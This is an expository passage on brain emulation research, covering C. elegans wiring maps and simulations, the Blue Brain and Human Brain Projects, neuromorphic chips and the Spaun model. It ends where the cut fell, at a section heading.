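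The map took 15 years. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, recount that White's team tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and instead traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed electron micrographs. The team counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass from one cell to the next. The map combined three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later teams mapped about ten individuals and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age. Nobody yet knows how much of that variation an emulation would have to capture.

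### What the wiring leaves out

Sandberg and Bostrom expected images to give only clues to how a synapse works, and findings in the worm support this. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the sending cell releases and the receiving cell's receptors. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give several examples in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which excites many cells, but its partner OLL has a receptor that lets in chloride when acetylcholine arrives, so SAAD inhibits OLL. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it also sends AIY a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and the overall effect is excitation.

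Peptides are a bigger problem for the wiring map than an occasional wrong sign. Neurons can release them into the fluid between cells, where they drift to any cell with a matching receptor, along routes the map doesn't show. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 peptides, and biochemists have identified 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor that responds to it.

The map also omits how each neuron behaves on its own. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes, and most probably signal by smooth changes in voltage, so a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron models them poorly. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who warn that nobody can go "from the wiring diagram to the dynamics of even two neurons" without knowing the strength and timing of the connections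 and the properties of the cells.

The map records the worm's synapses at one moment, but not the rule by which experience changes them. Without that rule, an emulated worm could not learn to associate a smell with food.

### Worms in software

An international collaboration launched OpenWorm in 2011 to fill these gaps as well as it could and build the whole animal in software. Its aim, according to *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014), is to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the developers joined two programs. c302 simulates the neurons, at levels of detail from integrate-and-fire units to compartment models, and Sibernetic simulates the soft body and the fluid or gel around it.

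Experimenters had measured only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so the developers estimated the others from related channels in other species. As of 2018, the model's neurons sent signals to its muscles but received none back from the body. The simulated worm could crawl, but it could not follow a scent, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn. Haspel and colleagues admire the project's treatment of muscles and swimming. They write that "data was the limiting factor all along" and blame the project's limits on experiments that nobody had done.

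In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm, which borrows OpenWorm's cell shapes and body and adds the missing return path, in which the body's movement changes what the worm senses and the senses drive the neurons. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the modellers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and derived the settings of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions.

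The modellers had no measurements for most of the synapses, so an optimisation program adjusted them until the model matched recordings from living worms. The recordings came from calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when calcium enters an active neuron. The program fitted the correlations between neurons, which measure how closely the activity of each pair rises and falls together. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. The modellers did not hold the program strictly to what biologists know about each neuron's transmitters, so a synapse in the model could excite where the real one inhibits.

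The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target. The review *The embodied brain* (2026) notes that experimenters had seen real worms move in the same way. Zigzagging is the only behaviour the model reproduces. When the modellers deleted the neurons' branches or connections, the network's activity became disordered and the worm moved forward less well.

*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*, a University of Washington thesis, describes modWorm, a model built from the complete connectome and seven modules for processes such as muscle contraction and the sense of posture. Its simulated body crawls forwards or backwards when the modeller stimulates the appropriate neurons or applies an external force. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) leaves out the body and concentrates on the neurons just upstream of those that drive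 the muscles. Its anatomy comes from the connectome and its physiological settings from brain imaging and electrical recordings. With realistic input, the network switches between activity for forward and backward movement at seemingly random moments, much as the real network does.

These models show that a network with the worm's wiring and suitable settings can move a worm's body. They are much weaker evidence that these settings match the real worm's, because an optimiser with many adjustable numbers can make many different networks crawl. Researchers have even trained a network with the worm's wiring to control the simulated body of a fly.

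### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues set out to measure each neuron's influence directly. They engineered worms whose neurons all carried a light-sensitive protein, a calcium indicator and a set of coloured labels that identify each cell. They immobilised a worm, shone a beam of light on a single neuron for a third or half of a second, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Thirty seconds later they moved to another neuron. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

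The recordings cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs, or 66 per cent of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent), stimulating one neuron changed the activity of the other reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. About 11 per cent of these effects were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because the method can detect inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

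In the worm, directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart. But in a large fraction of the directly connected pairs, stimulating one neuron had no effect on the other.

Comparing responses with direct synapse counts alone is not a fair test of the wiring diagram, because signals can also travel by indirect routes. Randi and colleagues therefore built a model that includes every route. They took the synapse weights from the connectome, inferred from gene expression whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. Then they stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of the real worm. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly in the worm. Across all pairs, however, the R² was below zero, which means the model's predictions were less accurate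 than guessing the average response every time.

Randi and colleagues let a computer choose the best strength and sign for each connection in the wiring diagram, without adding any that the anatomists had not seen. The fit improved but remained poor, which suggests that the diagram was missing more than strengths and signs.

The researchers suspected that peptides contributed to the mismatch between the worm's wiring and its neurons' responses. Worms with a mutation in the gene *unc-31* cannot properly release the packets in which neurons store peptides and some other signalling chemicals. In 18 such mutants, fewer pairs of neurons influenced each other, and the responses agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing connections, all weak. The model predicted that the neurons URX, ADL and AWB would not react to it, but all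 three responded strongly in normal worms and weakly or not at all in the mutants. A search for other pairs that communicate only through these packets found 53 candidates, and their signals travelled about as fast as signals between neurons in general.

The experiment has limits. The worms could not move, and even when free, the engineered strain crawls at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Stimulating neurons one at a time does not show how they act in combination. Some of the mismatch may also come from the model's assumptions and not from the wiring. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, another team treats the discrepancy as only apparent and tries to resolve it by fitting a connectome-constrained model to recordings made during stimulation. But whichever model is used, the measurements include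 wired pairs that did not respond and unwired pairs that did.

Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the two maps as networks in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*. At the coarsest scale, the signalling map divides into six groups of neurons. According to a conference abstract on this work, *Network architecture of neural signaling in C. elegans*, the boundaries of these groups do not match those in the wiring map. The exception is the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons form a distinct group in both maps.

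The connectome is still useful. When modellers fitted a simulation of the worm's nervous system to calcium recordings, constraining it with the wiring significantly improved their predictions of the activity of neurons they had withheld. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also recounts experiments in which silencing several of the best-connected neurons disrupted correlations across the whole brain. The wiring limits what the network can do, but many different networks are consistent with it.

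### Why watching is not enough

One might hope to find the missing numbers by recording the neurons for long enough, without disturbing them. A small example shows why this can fail. Suppose that neuron C drives A and B in exactly the same way, and that A and B both have synapses onto D. A modeller wants to predict D from A and B:

D(t+1) = a·A(t) + b·B(t)

Suppose the true strengths are a = 1 and b = 0. Because A and B always rise and fall together, a model with a = 0 and b = 1 fits the recording just as well, as does one with a = 3 and b = −2, in which B strongly inhibits D. The recording determines only the sum, a + b = 1, and another thousand hours of it would not determine a and b separately. If the experimenter switches on A alone with a pulse of light, they can measure a directly from D's response.

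Real neurons are noisier and never match perfectly, so long recordings help a little. Haspel and colleagues tested this on a simulated linear network of 100 neurons. Longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat, artificial stimulation improved them greatly, and combining the two worked best. Behaviour constrains the numbers even less than neural activity does.

Researchers can predict neural activity without knowing any of its causes. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on pooled recordings from 284 worms, with no biophysical model of the cells, and predicted the neurons' activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how the error fell with more data, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Such a network is a simulation rather than an emulation in the roadmap's sense.

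Haspel and colleagues propose to measure the input-output function of every neuron and muscle cell, which is the rule that predicts the cell's activity from the activity of all the cells that affect it. The rule would cover synapses, gap junctions and peptides, so a modeller would not need to know which of them carried the signal. The team would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive protein, so an average worm would have two such neurons and a single flash would stimulate both. A machine would line up ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope. The team estimates that this would take about 900,000 seconds of recording, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. They convert this to 250 days, but it is 250 hours. Randi and colleagues recorded for at most 75 hours, and only in the head.

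The finished model would have to produce the worm's basic behaviours, including crawling, turning, feeding and egg laying. A group of simulated worms, with the same variation as real worms, would have to react to any stimulus as a group of living worms does. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has published a budget for the project.

A related proposal, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, calls for taking several kinds of measurements from the same worm, since existing data come from different worms. Experimenters would stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then map its wiring and molecules, perhaps by expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so an ordinary light microscope can resolve fine detail. The hope is to learn how to infer a neuron's function from its molecules. That would matter for larger brains, because Haspel and colleagues think a human cortical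 neuron probably has too many inputs for anyone to measure its function by stimulation.

### Missing data or a failed idea

Critics of brain emulation often cite the worm. It has the simplest nervous system that anyone has studied closely, and anatomists finished its wiring diagram 40 years ago, but the diagram has not shown how the worm decides to turn. These critics argue that a copied structure explains nothing by itself, and that a diagram of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would disappoint for the same reason.

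Supporters of brain emulation reply that nobody has copied the worm yet. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that the hard part is getting the data to set the model's parameters. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons when it is immobilised and less than a third when it moves, partly because a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second. Researchers began using light to stimulate the worm's neurons only in 2005.

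Both sides are partly right. Randi's experiment supports the critics on the diagram, since even the best choice of strengths and signs could not turn the wiring into an accurate model. But this result, like Mandelbaum's objection, counts only against copying the wiring alone, and is little evidence about whether a full copy would work. Some data will always be missing, so the emulators can use their reply to excuse any failure unless they say beforehand how much data would be enough. Haspel and colleagues have done so, which makes their proposal a fair test.

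Suppose a team collects the 250 hours of recordings, uses them to set every neuron's input-output function, and never adjusts the model to make it crawl. The team then connects the model to a simulated body and compares its behaviour with that of living worms under conditions absent from the data, such as a dead neuron, a deleted ion channel or an unfamiliar mixture of smells. If the simulated worms react as the living ones do, the emulators were right that a lack of data was the obstacle. If they do not, and doubling the data does not help, a shortage of measurements would not explain the failure, and the modellers would have to look for causes that their input-output functions leave out.

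A working model would still not answer the critics' complaint about explanation. Someone would have to use it to explain why the worm turns when it does, in terms simpler than 302 separate functions. Haspel and colleagues expect experiments on a working model to lead to such explanations, but they consider the model itself only the first step. Their minimum standard also excludes learning, because the experiments they can run at scale last only minutes. Even a simulated worm that met this standard could fail the 2008 roadmap's test of whether an emulation remembers what the animal learned before the scan.

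## The Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of cortex

The people who modelled the worm had its wiring diagram but lacked good models of its cells. Henry Markram's neuroscience laboratory at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland had recorded from many single neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain, but nobody had a wiring diagram of the cortex.

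In 2005 Markram founded the Blue Brain Project to build cortex in software, cell by cell, with as much biological detail as possible. The philosopher Colombo's *Why build a virtual brain?* (2016) quotes the aim Markram set out in 2006, which was to simulate mammals' brains accurately and eventually to study how intelligence emerges in them. Arbib warned that duplicating a brain would explain nothing, but Markram expected the duplicate to lead to an explanation. Blue Brain ran until the end of 2024. A European offshoot, the Human Brain Project, received €607 million from the European Union between 2013 and 2023.

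### The quarrel over the cat

Blue Brain began as a partnership with IBM. The company wanted to show off Blue Gene/L, then the fastest supercomputer in the world, and the project's name alludes to IBM's nickname, Big Blue. The relationship soured when Dharmendra Modha started a competing simulation project at another IBM laboratory. Modha claimed to have simulated a mouse's brain in 2007 and a cat's in 2009. In a lecture earlier that year, Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years. He wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that Modha's cat simulation was a scam and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation", and he sent copies of the letter to reporters. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, reprints part of the letter.

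Modha focused on the number of cells, and he kept them simple so that a supercomputer could hold a great many. Markram cared about what each cell contained. He used compartment models with hundreds of segments per neuron, and in 2010 he complained that Modha's neurons were "missing 99.999% of the brain".

A later IBM simulation shows that cell count alone can be a poor measure of how closely a simulation resembles a brain. In 2012 Robert Preissl, Modha and colleagues simulated 65 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, connected in a pattern based on the wiring of a macaque monkey's brain. A human brain has only a third more neurons. But the simulation had 16 trillion synapses, or about 250 per neuron, while a real neuron has thousands.

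Colombo still thinks Markram's complaint was misguided, because it assumes one ideal of realism for every simulation. How realistic a model should be depends on what the modeller wants to learn. Preissl's team wanted to learn how a supercomputer copes with a brain-like load, and simple neurons were good enough for that. This is a fair defence of the 2012 work, but it doesn't excuse announcing a cat-scale brain simulation, which invites questions about how closely the model resembles a cat's brain.

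Seung thought the letter also cast doubt on Markram's own work, since anyone can solve a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain. Blue Brain's neurons were more faithful to real ones, but Seung saw no clear criterion by which the project could succeed or fail. Comparing a copy with the original only works once the copy is nearly finished, so until then the builders need another way to tell whether they are getting closer.

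### Building a patch of rat cortex

Markram's team offered something of the kind six years after the letter, when they published a simulated patch of cortex and compared it with real tissue. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled part of the area that processes touch on the hind limb of a two-week-old rat. The patch is as tall as the cortex is thick, about 2.08 millimetres, and its area is that of a circle with a radius of 0.21 millimetres. The team counted about 108,700 neurons per cubic millimetre in stained tissue, which fixes the number of cells:

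π × (0.21 mm)² × 2.08 mm ≈ 0.288 mm³

0.288 mm³ × 108,700 per mm³ ≈ 31,300 neurons

A human brain has about 2.7 million times as many.

Nobody could have measured each of those cells, so the team grouped them by type. Neurons of one type probably have similar ion channels in similar places, and if so, a modeller needs only one good model for each type. Seung points out that this would hardly help with the worm, because its 302 neurons fall into about 100 types, and nearly every cell shares its type only with its counterpart on the other side of the body.

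The team recorded from and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex. The stain showed 2,052 of them clearly enough for experts to classify. The team distinguished 55 types by shape and traced 1,009 neurons in three dimensions. Slicing had cut off some of the branches, so a program replaced the missing ones and then made many variants of each cell by slightly changing the angles and lengths of its branches. Another program placed the cells in the layers of cortex where each type occurs.

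The team sorted electrical recordings from more than 3,900 neurons into 11 firing patterns, such as firing steadily, stuttering or starting late. Combining these patterns with the cells' shapes gave 207 kinds of neuron. Each model neuron could have up to 13 kinds of ion channel, and an optimisation program adjusted the density of each channel until the model's spikes matched the recorded ones in features such as height, width and frequency. The team then tested the models on stimuli the program had not used and kept the roughly 40 per cent that passed.

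The connections required the most guesswork. A synapse was possible wherever a simulated axon came close enough to a simulated dendrite, and the patch had about 638 million such places, far more than the number of synapses in real tissue. A program removed most of them in three rounds. It deleted a random fraction, then every connection between two cells that had too few contacts, and finally more connections at random until the spacing of synapses along the axons matched measurements. This left about 37 million synapses, 6 per cent of the possible sites, which formed 8 million connections.

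Seung had objected to Blue Brain's method of wiring neurons, which he understood to follow Peters' rule, the theory that axons and dendrites collide by accident and form a synapse at each contact with some fixed probability. If the wiring was wrong, he wrote, the simulation would be wrong too. The pruning partly addresses his objection. An electron-microscope study had found that connected neurons share more synapses than a naive version of the rule predicts, and the same analysis of the simulated patch gave a comparable result.

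The simulation also required values for the strengths of its synapses. Neurons of the 55 types could form 1,941 kinds of connection, and experimenters had measured the strength of only a few. The team averaged the known values over broad classes, such as excitatory cells that contact inhibitory ones, and used the averages for the rest. They tested this method on ten kinds of connection that they had held back. The simulated signals correlated with the real ones at r = 0.6, so the averages accounted for about a third of the variation.

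Markram and colleagues estimate that only a fifth of the synapses on the patch's neurons come from other neurons in the patch. The simulation leaves out the rest, about 147 million synapses from elsewhere in the brain, and replaces their background effect with a current fed into each cell.

### What the patch reproduced

The most convincing result concerns calcium in the fluid around neurons, which makes synapses more likely to release their transmitter. Experimenters usually keep slices of brain in fluid with 2 millimoles of calcium per litre, while measurements in living brains give 0.9 to 1.1, rising to 1.3 as an animal falls asleep. At the higher concentration, the simulated neurons fired together in bursts about once a second. At 1.0, the bursts disappeared and the cells fired irregularly, at different times. The team then recorded from real slices with an array of 60 electrodes and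 found the same change. In the model, the change happens because lowering the calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones.

The team also simulated several published experiments on living animals without changing any of the model's settings, a strategy they called "zero tweak". In one experiment, researchers had flicked single whiskers of anaesthetised rats. The team imitated this with one pulse in 60 fibres from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. As in the rats, most cells that responded did so within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory cells tended to respond first. Fewer cells reduced their firing in the simulation than in the rats. Another experiment had found that some neurons, called "choristers", fire in step with the population, while others, called "soloists", do not. The simulated patch contained both, but somewhat too many choristers.

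The phrase "without tuning" needs a qualification, because the team ran all these comparisons close to the calcium level at which the patch switches between synchronous and irregular firing, around 1.25 millimoles per litre. Precisely timed triplets of spikes, which also occur in real cortex, appeared near that level but not at 1.0. Markram and colleagues conclude that living cortex operates near the switch. That may be right, but 1.25 is above the usual range for an awake animal, and the team had set the simulation near that level before comparing it with animals.

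The patch could not perform any task. Some of its neurons responded differently to two touches only 0.15 millimetres apart on the cortex, but nothing in the model used the difference. Its synapses could weaken or strengthen briefly but could not make lasting changes, so the patch could not learn. It also had no neuromodulators, gap junctions or glia, and did not show the slow alternation between active and silent periods that experimenters see in sleeping animals.

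The project's later model is about 140 times larger. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II, Physiology and experimentation)* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, covering eight neighbouring regions of the rat's touch cortex. Once the team had set the properties of the cells and synapses, they did not change them to improve the network's behaviour. They could adjust only ten numbers, all of which describe the missing input from other parts of the brain. With a single choice of those numbers, the model reproduced results from five laboratory studies, two of which the team had used for calibration, but it still performs no task.

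### Detail without a hypothesis

Many neuroscientists never expected the Blue Brain Project's simulation to explain how the cortex computes, and Colombo collects their objections. Matteo Carandini, who studies vision, wrote in 2012 that a vast simulation with every subcellular detail "is not likely to shed light on the underlying computations". To explain how a circuit produces behaviour, researchers have to propose what it computes and by what steps, and then test the proposal, which they cannot get just by assembling the circuit's parts. Olaf Sporns, a specialist in brain networks, argued that the success of Markram's plans depended on knowing how neurons are organised into networks, and that little of that knowledge existed.

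Chris Eliasmith and Oliver Trujillo argued in 2014 that large brain models are useful only if modellers tie them closely to behaviour and can vary the amount of detail, down to very simple versions. Eliasmith had a stake in the debate because he led the team that built Spaun, a rival model that has far simpler neurons but, unlike Blue Brain's, performs tasks.

One of the 2015 results supports the critics. Neurons in living cortex often fire almost independently of one another even though many of them share inputs, which had puzzled researchers. In the simulated patch, the excitatory input to different cells rose and fell together, but inhibitory input cancelled most of it. Alfonso Renart and colleagues had already shown in 2010, with a theoretical model, that this could happen. The detailed simulation added evidence that the mechanism works among realistic cells, but the explanation came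 from the simpler model.

Markram's team replied that a simulation is a research instrument. Isbister and colleagues describe theirs as a complement to laboratory work, since a researcher can reach and change any component of the model and see what happens to the rest. In the 2015 patch, Markram's team silenced one class of cell at a time. Silencing the inhibitory cells that target other neurons' cell bodies pushed the network towards synchronous bursts more strongly than silencing other inhibitory cells did. A later study, *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, used a version with 211,712 neurons to examine groups of cells that fire together and the wiring that underlies them. Either would be very hard to do in a living rat.

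The reply is reasonable up to a point, since a telescope is useful without explaining the planets. But a simulation, unlike a telescope, shows the consequences of what the modellers put in. In the 2026 study, for example, the model's original wiring did not capture certain inhibitory cells' preference for particular targets, which electron microscopy had revealed. When the team rewired the model to match, inhibitory cells received more inhibition, and the excitatory cells' responses to a stimulus grew in the upper layers and shrank in the deeper ones. Results that depend on such details remain predictions until somebody checks them in real tissue, as the team did with calcium.

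Part of the disagreement comes from the word "simulation". Yadin Dudai, who studies memory, and the philosopher Kathinka Evers argued in a 2014 article that its meaning and goals differ between disciplines. An engineer who simulates a bridge already knows the relevant laws and wants to find out whether the bridge will stand, whereas someone who simulates cortex is partly trying to discover the laws and cannot treat a lifelike result as proof of having found them.

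### The Human Brain Project

Markram had meanwhile persuaded the European Commission to back a larger project. The Human Brain Project began in October 2013 and eventually involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions. Its grant proposal promised computing infrastructure for brain research and, ultimately, a system that would emulate the brain's computational capabilities. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review by outside experts for the Commission, describes what followed.

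In July 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission for a review of the project's governance and scientific approach, and for an independent steering committee. The project's board agreed to mediation that September, and a 27-member committee reported in March 2015. Its advice, which was close to what Carandini and Sporns had wanted, was to set a few concrete goals that the project could reach in the time available, describe them faithfully in public, and bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, the fields that study what the brain does as a whole.

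The consortium accepted the recommendations and replaced its leadership. Katrin Amunts, who specialises in mapping the human brain, was scientific director from 2016 until the project ended. The project shifted its emphasis from one large simulation to shared tools: a detailed atlas of the human brain and an online platform, EBRAINS, where researchers can find data, models and computing time.

One of the project's most promising medical results comes from a model with no individual neurons. Researchers build a network from the brain scans of a patient whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Each node represents a brain region, and a few equations describe how a seizure starts and spreads there. The researchers fit the equations to recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain to estimate where the seizures begin, which may help a surgeon decide what to remove. In mid-2024 a trial planned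 for 356 patients was still testing whether using the model improves the outcome of surgery. The model is at level 3 on the 2008 roadmap's scale, which most of the workshop's participants thought too coarse for emulating a brain.

The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. Pipa and colleagues still judge it very favourably and credit it with changing how neuroscientists share data and work together. They also write that the human brain is "still not fully understood", that the whole-brain models cannot yet represent processes such as cognition, and that most researchers lack the means to simulate large models at the scale of cells. They think the early research on cognition was poorly connected to the rest of the project.

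Blue Brain closed a year later, and its leaders said it had accomplished its mission. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes that mission as overcoming the main obstacles to reconstructing a mouse's brain in software, with detailed models for most regions and simplified ones for the less well known. The models capture average information about neurons and their connections rather than copying a particular brain, so even a perfect one would not hold any real mouse's memories. A foundation now offers the software to researchers for their own experiments. The result is useful but much smaller than the simulated human brain that Markram had promised for 2019.

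### Lessons about computers

Colombo asks what scientists had actually learned from simulating millions or billions of neurons, and answers that for some of the largest simulations, they had learned about the machines. His main example is the IBM simulation of 2012. If N neurons have S synapses each and fire H times a second, a computer must deliver N × H × S signals for every second of simulated time. For that network, firing 8.1 times a second on average, the load was:

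6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 8.1 × 250 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ signals

The computer needed 388 seconds to simulate one second, but the program scaled almost perfectly. More processors shortened a fixed job nearly in proportion, and when the network and the number of processors grew together, the running time hardly changed. This is useful to engineers who design large machines. It adds nothing to our knowledge of monkeys, which Preissl's team had not set out to study. They used the brain as a benchmark because it needs so little power.

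The argument fits IBM's work better than Markram's. The journal accepted Colombo's article in May 2015, five months before the rat patch appeared, and the calcium experiment did reveal something about brain tissue. But Colombo had allowed that large simulations might explain some of the physics of neural networks. He doubted that they offered new insight into how brains produce intelligent behaviour, and neither the patch nor its successor contradicts him.

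The engineering is useful for neuromorphic hardware, chips that imitate the way brains compute. A conventional computer keeps its data in a memory separate from the processor, and a central clock sets the pace. In a brain, billions of slow units work in parallel without a common clock, and the connections that carry signals also store what the brain has learned. Neuromorphic chips follow this plan, with many small circuits that run in parallel and exchange brief pulses like neurons' spikes. A circuit that receives no pulses does little, which saves power.

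The Human Brain Project supported two such systems. SpiNNaker, from a British project, links large numbers of conventional digital processors through a network designed for spikes. It runs at the speed of a real brain, which suits robots. BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits whose voltages behave like a neuron's, so the circuits physically reproduce the equations instead of calculating them. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biology and could simulate a day of network activity in under nine seconds. This speed is very attractive to researchers who study learning, because a supercomputer typically takes minutes to simulate one second of a large, detailed network.

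Both systems predate the Human Brain Project, so they are only partly by-products of it. The project funded the software that gave outside researchers access to them, and it supported a second generation of each. Pipa and colleagues report that in mid-2024 these two and Intel's Loihi were the only large neuromorphic systems in operation. SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, sells the second version of SpiNNaker and runs pilot projects with the carmaker BMW and the chipmaker Infineon.

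The hardware's designers first aimed to model brains, but over the decade their interest moved towards running AI on less energy. SpiNNaker was the first system to simulate a standard small circuit of cortex in real time, but groups using conventional supercomputers and graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, later matched it with newer technology.

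## Spaun and Centaur: two simplified models of the mind

A modeller can simplify a brain instead of copying it, keeping only the features that seem to matter for thinking. Psychologists began doing this with computer programs in the 1950s, long before anyone could simulate a patch of cortex. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, wrote the General Problem Solver, which compared the current state of a puzzle with the goal and looked for an operation that would reduce a difference between them. If that operation wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new, smaller goal. Newell and Simon also asked students to think aloud while solving logic puzzles, and compared what the students said with the program's steps. The program modelled only the steps of a person's reasoning and contained nothing like a neuron.

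ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, divides the mind into a store of facts and a set of if-then rules. A fact becomes easier to retrieve with practice and harder with disuse, and each rule takes about a twentieth of a second to apply. A model built in ACT-R therefore predicts both how long somebody will take to do a sum and whether the answer will be right.

In 1973 Newell complained that psychology was accumulating isolated findings, each with its own small model, and making little progress in connecting them. A model of how people memorise lists and another of how they choose between gambles are not enough to model a mind, because they don't explain how one person switches between the two tasks and carries results from one to the other. Newell wanted unified theories, in which a single set of mechanisms accounts for many tasks. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in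 *Not Even Wrong*, name ACT-R and Soar, a program Newell helped develop, as the most prominent attempts.

### Spaun: symbols in spiking neurons

Eliasmith and colleagues (2012), in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, tried to unify many tasks in Spaun, a model made of 2.5 million simple simulated spiking neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain. Spaun's only input is 28-by-28-pixel images of typed or handwritten characters, and it answers by writing with a simulated arm that has mass, length and inertia.

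The neurons carry symbols that Eliasmith calls semantic pointers, which are patterns of firing across a group of neurons that stand for a list of numbers. Each neuron fires fastest for its own preferred list and more slowly the further the current list is from it, so a weighted sum of the group's spikes recovers the numbers. The list is much shorter than the thing it represents. Spaun's visual areas reduce the 784 pixels of an image to a short list of features, and its motor areas expand a short command into forces at the joints of the arm. Eliasmith and colleagues point to a similar compression in the real visual system, where the number of cells falls from the first visual area of the cortex to the last.

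To remember a sequence, Spaun has to store which digit came where. It combines the digit's list a with a list b for the position, using an operation called circular convolution:

(a ⊗ b)ₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ bₖ₋ⱼ  (positions wrap around at the ends)

In the simplest case b is a single 1 among zeros, and the operation just slides the digit's numbers along, with any that fall off the end reappearing at the start. Suppose that the first position slides them by one place and the second by two, and that the digits are:

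FIVE = (1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1)

TWO = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1)

To store "5, 2", slide FIVE by one place and TWO by two, and add the results:

(−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1) + (−1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) = (−2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Eight numbers now hold two digits. To find the second digit, the sum is slid back by two places, which gives (2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2). This result is compared with each known digit by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. TWO scores 8 and FIVE scores 0. To find the first digit, the sum is slid back by one place instead. FIVE scores 8, but TWO scores 4 because the leftovers of the second digit happen to resemble it, so the correct digit leads by 4 instead of 8. Every extra digit adds more leftovers, and neurons are noisy, so long lists of digits produce mistakes. Spaun uses many more than eight numbers, which keeps the leftovers small.

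Spaun's parts correspond to regions of the brain. Signals from the image pass through the visual areas to the inferior temporal cortex, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds the list in memory. Other prefrontal areas compute relations between items and the value of rewards, and the motor areas drive the arm. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, select the next action. One of them, the striatum, scores each possible action, and another suppresses all but the highest-scoring one. The selected action changes how signals are routed between areas, so the same circuits can perform all eight tasks. Spaun also matches neurotransmitters to regions, such as the inhibitory transmitter GABA in the basal ganglia.

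An "A" followed by a number specifies which task Spaun should do. Most of the examples below come from a poster by the University of Waterloo, where Eliasmith works.

| Code | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy a digit in the same handwriting | |
| A1 | Recognise a digit and write it in Spaun's own hand | |
| A2 | Find out which of three choices pays best, while the odds can change | |
| A3 | Repeat a list | 0 1 5 8 7 3 → 0 1 5 8 7 3 |
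| A4 | Count on from a number | Start at 3, count 5 → 8 |
| A5 | Answer a question about a list | Second number in 0 1 5 8 7 3 → 1 |
| A6 | Infer a pattern and apply it | 0014 → 14, 0094 → 94, 0074 → 74 |
| A7 | Complete a reasoning puzzle | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55 → 555 |

### One list, from image to drawing

Suppose the input is A 3 [ 5 2 ] ?, which is the instruction to repeat the list "5, 2". Each character appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. The "A" and the "3" cause the basal ganglia to switch Spaun into a state for storing what it sees. The image of the 5 arrives 0.9 seconds after the start. The visual areas compress its pixels into a pattern that describes the shape, and another group of neurons maps this to the pattern for the concept FIVE, which is the same regardless of handwriting. Spaun binds FIVE to the first position and adds the result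 to its memory. It then does the same with the 2, binding it to the second position.

When the question mark appears at 1.8 seconds, the basal ganglia reroute the signals. Spaun extracts the item bound to the first position, identifies FIVE as the closest match, and looks up the motor command for writing a 5. The motor areas expand the command into torques, and the arm draws the digit. Spaun then repeats these steps for the second position. According to SciTechDaily, a computer needed hours to simulate one second of this process.

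### Human errors, and the limits of eight tasks

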